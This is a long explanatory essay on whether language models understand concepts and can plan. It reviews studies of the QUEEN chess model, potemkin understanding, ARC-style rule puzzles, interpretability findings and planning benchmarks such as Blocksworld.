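Most of the chess skill came from Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of QUEEN that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations, and tested it before the seven rounds. It was rated 514, the rating a model gets for losing every game, and it avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. Leaving out the question-and-answer training reduced performance at least as much. The finished QUEEN still plays less well than Leela alone, so some of Leela's skill did not carry over to the language model. GPT-5.6 Sol's examples were not essential, since a version that started from explanations assembled by a program reached a rating of 2497 in three rounds.

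### How good the explanations are

Bhaskar and colleagues first checked whether each model's predicted line of play contained mistakes. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6% of the time, against 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. QUEEN's whole line was free of mistakes in 68.8% of puzzles, against 66.9% for Gemini. So when QUEEN found a sound first move, it got the rest right about 75% of the time, while Gemini did so 81% of the time. Line length may explain part of this difference, but QUEEN's advantage lies mostly in choosing the first move rather than in working out what follows.

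GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the text of the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for considering the right alternatives, level with Sol and just behind Gemini. It scored 2.76 for chess concepts, such as using terms like "pin" and "fork" correctly and describing the purpose of each move accurately, while Gemini scored 3.30 and Sol 3.61. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rating is 875 points below QUEEN's, scored 2.94 for chess concepts.

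The judge gave its own explanations the highest mark for concepts, so chess players might rank the models differently. But if the marks are roughly right, the training that made QUEEN a much stronger player still left it with a weaker grasp of chess concepts than general models that play far worse. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the method cannot teach the model to describe patterns it has never seen described, and that false descriptions can pass from one round to the next when the analyses are merged. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that attaching a language model to a strong planner will be enough to give the planner human-like concepts.

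A good explanation might also have little to do with why the model chose the move. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called C1 on explanations written by another language model, which had been given Stockfish's solution to each puzzle and told to write as if it were discovering the answer. They then trained C1 with a reward that depended only on its final move, so nothing rewarded it for accurately describing how it reached its answer. C1 solved 48.1% of a set of puzzles, compared with 40.8% for the model that wrote the explanations, but it lost all 32 of the full games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play.

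QUEEN's training text is better in this respect, because it summarises analyses that the model actually made of the positions after each move. During a game, though, QUEEN writes its explanation in a single pass without going through those positions one by one, and Leela's activations may have determined the move before the first word. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's choice and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is only weak evidence against copying, because an imperfect copy would also often differ when several moves are almost equal. A more direct test would be to change a claim in the explanation, for example by writing that a defended pawn is undefended, and see whether QUEEN changes its move.

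### How well general models play chess

QUEEN's results look impressive beside those of general language models from a year or so earlier. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Only reasoning models won more often than they lost. Non-reasoning models won 0.7% of their games on average and forfeited 72% by failing to give a valid move or command in time, although they could ask for a list of legal moves. The best model that played against a real chess program, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, rated about 758. That rating is based on Chess.com's scale and QUEEN's 2697 is from a different site, so the difference between the two numbers is not meaningful.

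*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a slightly better comparison. None of the 13 general models it tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are now well above that level on a scale also tied to Lichess, without information from a specialist chess network. The test conditions differed, but general models have clearly improved a great deal. They are still below the median FIDE Master, who is rated 2470 and holds a title two ranks below grandmaster.

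Writing out their reasoning accounts for some of the models' skill. When Liu and colleagues made models answer without doing so, nearly all of them played badly. This reasoning can be long. On Tang and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 wrote an average of 12,193 tokens per puzzle and solved 76.7%, ranging from 95% of the beginners' puzzles to 31% of the hardest. C1 used 178 tokens but solved far fewer puzzles.

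Developers can also train chess into the general model itself instead of attaching a chess network. Tang and colleagues say that earlier attempts with reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement because the models found too few good moves for the reward to reinforce. Liu and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-8B, an open model that had been near the bottom of their rankings. They trained it on conversations about chess and records of other models' games, then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. When given a list of legal moves, it became the best of the models that do not reason at length. It still could not beat Maia-1100. Unlike the game-trained network of Schultz and colleagues, though, it could apply what it had learned from chess to other subjects, and it improved at programming, mathematics and logic puzzles.

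## Do language models grasp concepts or only describe them?

QUEEN chose strong chess moves but explained them poorly. Critics of language models usually suspect the opposite fault, that a model can explain an idea but not use it. Behavioural tests can show whether a model uses an idea correctly, but not how. Comparisons with people can show whether it groups things as they do, although the reasons for the groupings may differ. Experiments on a network's activations can show which representations it relies on, but so far they cover only small networks or a narrow range of ideas.

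### Why an exam can mislead

Mancoridis and colleagues put their point about human exams into formal terms. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

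if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody with a human misunderstanding can get every question in S right.

A model can pass a test of a concept without understanding it, which Mancoridis and colleagues call "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly nothing but façades. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways: some expect lines of five, eight and five syllables, and others accept any poem of three lines. Two questions are then enough to catch both mistakes. One shows a real haiku about autumn, which the first group will reject, and the other shows a three-line poem about traffic with four syllables in each line, which the second group will accept. A model that accepts any three-line poem that mentions a season will get both questions right but misjudge many other poems. The test works on people only because no person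 makes the model's mistake.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had correctly defined. Economics students wrote examples for the game theory questions, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases. The models nearly always gave correct definitions but often failed to apply the concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at producing examples, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL was the worst, failing 62% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, did no better than the others overall and failed 52% of the editing tasks.

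A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without understanding them. If so, stating a definition correctly doesn't prove understanding even in people, and a model that fails afterwards may be failing as people do. The post also criticises the study for not testing people, though its writer doubts that they would fail as often as the models did. The post wrongly halves all three failure rates. Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate, so that guessing would score 1.

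In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues required models to answer several classification questions correctly as well as define the concept. Models that did so were only modestly more likely to answer all of ten further questions correctly than when only the definition was required. That is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The study gives good reason not to trust a model's definitions as evidence of understanding, but without human scores it can't show how far the failures differ from people's.

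A separate experiment tested whether models were consistent with themselves. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged it in a new conversation. GPT-4o's rate of disagreement with itself was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is chance, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.04 and o3-mini's was 0.03. Reasoning models lost this advantage in a harder version, where the model wrote new questions, answered them either correctly or slightly wrongly, and then marked the answers. In that version, o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.46. This may be because the harder version partly measures how small the model's deliberate errors are and how strictly it marks.

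GPT-4o's results also raise a problem for the formal argument, because a model that rejects its own examples does not have a single interpretation f, right or wrong. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer an explanation by comparing a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day's jurors read the notes left by earlier jurors, add their own and go home. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury still returns one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a model's answers. The mechanisms that produce a good definition may differ from those that produce a poem, so inferring one ability from the other is much riskier for a model than for a person.

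### How newer models do

The best models have nearly closed some gaps. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a familiar term a new meaning. For example, a prompt might redefine π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the normal meaning about 98% of the time. The task is a one-step version of telling a player that keys now lock doors, so it does not show whether a model would keep using the new meaning through a long plan.

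Other gaps depend heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character knows with questions that require using that knowledge. For example, a shopper doesn't know a sealed chocolate box is empty, so she will pay for it as usual. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second kind of question. On another, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying the knowledge than at stating it. Part of the SimpleToM gap could be recovered, which suggests the models had some of the ability but did not use it.

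Consistency is uneven too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested how often ten models contradicted their own answers across 491 concepts. Gemini 3 and the much older GPT-4o almost never did so on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent on closely related tests. Consistency is only part of understanding, since a model that always classed whales as fish would be consistent but wrong.

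Models sometimes fail even at judging definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions altered to make them false, and found 69 that every model accepted. One defined a "conversational" system as one whose interaction resembles a human dialogue, leaving out that the interaction must be between the system and a user. The paper acknowledges that people would find such omissions hard to spot. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The paper suggests that wide background knowledge may lead a model to fill in the missing condition without noticing the omission.

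### Solving a puzzle by the intended rule

It is hard to rule out that a model has memorised examples of a familiar concept. Puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC-AGI reduce this risk because each has its own rule. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has used them to test whether models that give the right answer have also found the intended rule.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 grid puzzles based on 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. The models had to give the answer and state the rule in words. When the grids were given as text, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% people solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or was not the one the designers intended,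 compared with about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and could not have used the numbers. The researchers also could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's.

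Accuracy can also understate how well a model grasps a concept. Given the puzzles as images, o3 solved only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a later study by the same group, applied the Potemkin approach to newer models. It took 400 of the original ARC-AGI puzzles and added five tests of each rule. The model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 but passed all five tests nearly twice as often. On 50 new puzzles the group made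 by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass them all only 59% of the time. A smaller experiment, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test, gives a better idea of the problem. The programs it had written for these puzzles kept working on thousands of new cases, so it had stated the rules correctly. Yet when the researchers ran ten new rounds of tests on each puzzle, GPT-5.4 failed at least one test in about 30% of the rounds.

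This may mostly be unreliability, though it looks like potemkin understanding. Each test began a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples. On the same 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of five different tests in 25.5% of trials, and at least one of five tests of the same kind in 20.2%. Varying how the model had to use the rule therefore added only about five percentage points. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

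Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on another result. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time. However, a wrong answer nearly always conflicts with a correct program, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. It does not show how often models that know a rule then break it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability more directly by giving models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best of eight open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Its scores also varied widely by concept, from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a figure to 36% on same and different and 33% on counting. The counting score may partly reflect an unusual way of displaying the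 count.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network on only these puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the reasoning models, which had seen only three. The result suggests that some failures come from having too little evidence to identify a rule, though Chollet would count the extra examples against the network.

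### Do models group things as people do?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a game of odd one out. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected about 4.7 million choices from an OpenAI model and a Google model. Each choice involved three of 1,854 everyday objects. From the choices, they calculated a list of 66 numbers for each object. If x_i, x_j and x_k are the lists for three objects, the chance that the first two go together is

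p(i, j) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [ exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k) ]

The dot product x_i · x_j is large when both objects score highly on the same dimensions. A hammer and a saw would both score highly on a dimension for tools, so a banana would be the odd one out. Nobody chose the dimensions in advance, but most were easy to name, and they resembled the dimensions that explain people's choices.

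Most of these choices are easy, though. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) tested finer distinctions, using classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical things were of their category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. Models' representations of words formed broad categories much like people's but reflected these differences in typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress information more aggressively, while human categories keep details that are useful in particular situations. The two studies are compatible because Du and colleagues analysed the models' choices, while Shani and colleagues mainly analysed their internal representations of single words.

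The puzzle rules collected by Mitchell's group show a similar difference. People's rules more often included words such as "object", "line" and "square", while models' rules more often included "cell", "row" and "value". Again, this may be partly because only the models were reading rows of numbers.

Models also make mistakes that would seem odd in a person. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. It also reports that models do much worse at familiar tasks when one rule is changed, such as doing arithmetic in base 9. People also find reversed questions and changed rules harder, but someone who understands carrying can usually work out base 9 with care. Reasoning models have improved a great deal on tasks like these, although they still do better when the correct answer is a likely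 piece of text.

### What networks represent inside

The first widely discussed evidence came from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small auxiliary network that reads particular information from a model's activations, and it identified with high accuracy which squares were empty and which player held the others. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, Othello-GPT began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had therefore built a representation of the board from text-like data and used it to predict moves. This counts against the argument that form alone can never lead to anything beyond form, although a board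 game with exact rules is a very favourable case.

Later work found that networks can predict well from a much less coherent model. Vafa, one of the authors of the Potemkin study, and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The networks almost always suggested a legal next turn. The researchers then checked two things that any accurate map would guarantee:

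- If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both.
- If two routes lead to different junctions, the network should be able to tell them apart by the continuations it allows.

The networks often failed these checks. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have needed flyovers. The networks gave good directions on ordinary routes but much worse ones after forced detours.

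In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test with planets. A network trained on orbits predicted positions accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of data. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits without learning the mechanics behind them. These were small networks trained on a single kind of data, so the results do not show what a large language model lacks, but they do count against Branwen's inference from good prediction to an accurate model of the world.

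Evidence from large models is newer. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read a puzzle's examples, and compared them with its activations for two other puzzles. One involved the same operation as the first, such as recolouring or moving an object, and the other involved a different operation. In a middle layer, the puzzle with the same operation was closer to the first 73.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, the figure was 64.5%. So the model seems to organise puzzles more by what the solver must do than by the concept the designers intended. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they could not tell whether the model uses this organisation to find its answers.

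Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether describing an idea and using it depend on the same thing. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds representations that a model is ready to put into words. It first calculates, for each layer ℓ,

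J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations of layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ for those of the last layer at the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′, and E is the average over many positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging picks out what the model tends to output across many contexts rather than in a single one. The researchers then multiply a layer's activations by J_ℓ and by the matrix that converts the model's last-layer activations into word scores. This gives a ranked list of words that the layer's activations make the model more likely to output, now or later.

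When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the small set of representations that the lens finds. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, the model can also use one representation for several purposes, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active in the J-space.

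In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although the training had not rewarded better behaviour in those situations. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the representations that training had added to the J-space. What the model was ready to say had therefore affected what it did, which suggests that its descriptions are connected to the rest of its processing.

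Most of the evidence concerns a single company's models. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as approximate and incomplete. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with the team while it was in progress, and some of the later findings came partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. A representation that makes a model ready to say "France" also may not contain everything a person understands by the word.

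### Which claims survive

Language models now seem to have concepts, unless "concept" means something that requires a body or conscious experience. Astra follows new definitions almost perfectly, and suppressing a small set of representations harms complex reasoning but leaves fluent speech intact. Both findings would be hard to explain if models could only repeat definitions.

The claim that models' concepts are patchy has the most support. It holds across very different tests, and for models from 2026 as well as those in the original Potemkin study. But "patchy" covers at least two faults. A model may lack part of an idea, as the poor scores on "same" and "different" suggest, or it may have the idea but apply it unreliably, as GPT-5.4 did with rules it had already turned into working programs. More reasoning or a second attempt could fix unreliable use but might do little for a missing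 part of an idea.

Language models' concepts match people's only for broad categories. Models group hammers with saws, as people do, but their judgments of which birds are typical are less human-like, and they sometimes solve a puzzle by a rule that few people would think of. An unfamiliar rule is not necessarily worse, and a superhuman planner might need some. But these differences become a problem when someone describes a situation in words and the model applies a concept differently than they would, in a case no one has checked.

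Unreliable concepts also cause more problems in planning than in conversation, because a plan can depend on dozens of judgements, while a single answer may depend on only one. Errors in a plan compound, as in LeCun's calculation, unless the model catches them.

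## Can a language model plan without an outside search program?

Until late 2024, most evidence suggested that a language model could not plan without an outside search program. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested a series of language models on small puzzles that a conventional planning program solves in under a second, and the models failed most of them. Reasoning models now do far better on such puzzles, but they still have trouble with tasks that require ruling out possibilities.

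### A puzzle with blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) bases its tests on problems used in competitions between planning programs. The best known is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges stacks of coloured blocks on a table. The prompt lists four actions (pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block) and the conditions for each. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

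In one task, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange one.
2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red one.

GPT-4's plan also moved the red block onto the table, which was unnecessary. The plan still counted as correct because it reached the goal when a program carried it out step by step.

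Most attempts were less successful. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used 600 tasks with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved 6 of them and GPT-4 solved 210. Of 50 people who tried one task each, 39 produced a valid plan.

The researchers then disguised the puzzle. One version used misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and an empty hand became "harmony". Another used random strings of letters and digits. The prompt still stated every rule, so the puzzle was logically the same, and a planning program would solve it just as easily. GPT-4 solved one task with the misleading words and none with the random strings.

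GPT-4 evidently relied on what it had read about stacking blocks. That doesn't prove it did no planning, because people also find it easier to reason about familiar things, and the 50 volunteers saw only the plain version.

### The argument that models retrieve plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, drew a general conclusion from results like these. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

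1. A language model spends the same time on every token, however hard the question is. Reasoning should take longer on harder problems, so the model must be doing something else.
2. What it does is approximate retrieval, which means recalling plans for similar situations. This would explain why changing the words does so much harm.
3. Planning requires knowing what actions do and also fitting them together so that one does not undo another. Text teaches a model the former. Its advice on organising a wedding can pass for a plan because nobody checks whether the steps would work in that order.
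4. A model cannot reliably check its own plans either. GPT-4 was no better at judging solutions to a map-colouring type of problem than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected some that were correct.

Some researchers recommend having the model propose plans while an outside program checks them and reports any errors. In the 2023 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 received up to 15 rounds of feedback on 50 Blocksworld tasks that it had previously failed, and solved 41. When misleading words replaced the usual terms in the tasks, it solved only 5 of 50. The checker guarantees that any plan it accepts will work, but the method fails if the model never proposes one that does.

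One answer to the claim about time per token is that a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this changes the original prompt or the training. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) gave them some support. It reports that examples of step-by-step planning helped GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only when the new tasks closely resembled the examples and involved no more than a handful of blocks. But a reasoning model writes out its working without such examples and adjusts the length to the problem.

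The claim about retrieval is harder to test. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks raised its score from 6 to 122 out of 600. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that this kind of training only turns planning into retrieval from memory. MuZero's policy would also count as retrieval by that standard, because it was trained to directly output the moves that its search had found. A more informative test is whether a trained system can handle problems that are much larger than the ones it learned from, or that have different rules.

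OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, had mixed results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the 600 plain tasks, 52.8% of the versions disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of the versions disguised with random strings. No earlier model had exceeded 62.6% on the plain tasks or 5% on the disguised ones. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and gave a full plan for 54. It was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred tasks, while a conventional planner on a personal computer solved all 600 plain tasks in about a quarter of a second each.

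### The 2026 results

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they later updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use any tools. A program checked every plan.

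The researchers also ran three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes for each task. The table compares the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, with two of the language models by the number of tasks solved out of 45. "Disguised" means that the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
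|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
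| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all the progress within OpenAI's series came with GPT-5. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves, at least if planning means producing a sequence of actions that works.

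Gemini's overall lead is narrow and depends on which domains the test included. It beat Scorpion Maidu by a wide margin in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and lost in four of the other domains. Using whichever of the three conventional planners did best in each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

Gemini's results on the disguised tasks show that it does not depend much on familiar words. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it might have remembered how to solve them. But its total fell by seven tasks across those four domains and also by seven across the four it never identified, where it still solved 134 of the 180 disguised tasks. Memory of known puzzles is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, though it can't be ruled out completely, because a model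 could recognise a domain without writing so in its chain of thought.

The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners are still clearly better at it. The language models also require far more hardware. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, while each planner used one ordinary processor core and 8 gigabytes.

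Beating a planning program also doesn't make a model superhuman. Corrêa and colleagues did not test people, and a patient person could solve a Blocksworld task of any size by taking all the stacks apart and then building the required ones. A programmer could automate this method in a few lines of code. The conventional planners fail on some large tasks because they have to work for any set of rules and have no such shortcuts built in.

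### Two abilities, only one of which improves

Huang and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in July 2026. They asked 1,040 questions about parts of planning, 130 of each of eight types. Some were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what would be true after a given action. Others were about everything that could happen, such as whether a situation is reachable or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan (known as landmarks).

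The researchers compared several statistical models of which questions each language model got right. The best balance between accuracy and simplicity came from a model with two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's levels of the two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question for each. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance of handling the single steps in a question but a 20% chance of surveying the possibilities correctly, its chance of a right answer is 18%. Perfect handling of single steps would raise that only to 20%.

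Only the ability to judge single steps, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The ability to survey what is possible, which they call structural enumeration, hardly changed. Models were also much better at judging a suggested answer than at producing one. With a chain of thought, they answered 77% of reachability questions correctly in yes-or-no form and 28.5% in open form. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no version, so the real gap is smaller than these scores suggest.

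Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable situations. Its score on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, which suggests that it could use such a list but had trouble producing one. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly.

These experiments only partly support the theory. The complete list hardly changed scores on the other two types of question that depend on surveying the possibilities. Landmark scores fell from 53.8% to 52.3%, a difference of two questions, and scores on whether an action could ever become possible rose from 6.9% to 10.0%, a difference of four. A general memory aid with no list of possibilities, however, raised the landmark score to 65.4%. The two abilities are a useful way to summarize the results, but it is not yet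 clear that poor enumeration explains all the failures.

### Why the two findings can both be true

One reason is that the studies tested different models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that large commercial systems might have abilities that the smaller open models they tested lacked.

The tasks also differed in that a model needs only one route to the goal to find a valid plan, but must rule out every route to show that a goal is impossible. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by unstacking all the blocks and then rebuilding. This takes at most four actions per block and almost no search, though the model has to keep track of the blocks over hundreds of steps. That tracking ability is what improved in Huang and colleagues' models.

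A very long plan is not always hard to find. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps and was for moving passengers by lift. Carrying passengers one at a time takes at most four steps per passenger: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination and let the passenger out. The largest lift task had 470 passengers, so even this crude method would need at most 1,880 steps.

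Sokoban is a better test of search because there is no such easy method. A player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, so a planner has to anticipate dead ends well in advance. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found in *SokoBench* that reasoning models got steadily worse at simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving the models conventional planning tools helped only modestly, which Monti and colleagues take as a sign of limits in the models' architecture. But models can write valid plans of more than 200 steps in other domains, so the number of steps cannot be the whole problem.

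These results also fit o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals. Language models can now plan without an outside search program when a workable method exists and they can find it. They are weaker when they must examine many possibilities and reject nearly all of them to succeed. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro or a later model on Huang and colleagues' questions would show whether only smaller models have this weakness.

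### How written working can do the job of search

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use the text as a memory. In the Blocksworld task with the yellow and orange blocks, the working might go like this:

1. The model considers picking up the orange block and notes that this is impossible because the yellow one is on top.
2. It considers unstacking the yellow block and writes down the new situation.
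3. It considers putting the yellow block on the red one, then notes that the red block would no longer be clear.
4. It returns to the situation it wrote down in step 2 and puts the yellow block on the table instead.

The model has done the same kinds of work as MuZero's search, much as Schultz and colleagues' network did when it wrote out its searches in board games. However, nothing forces a model to explore systematically. It may overlook a promising action, or describe a situation incorrectly and base everything that follows on the mistake.

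Reasoning models learn to work this way because it earns reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, training led the model to check its steps, correct them and try other approaches when one failed. It used fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens, using fewer than 7,000 for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. This undermines the argument that a language model cannot be reasoning because it spends no longer on hard questions than on easy ones.

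### Whether more thinking time helps

MuZero got much better at Go when it had more time to search, but in Atari games the gains soon stopped. Language models can also benefit from more time, depending on how they use it.

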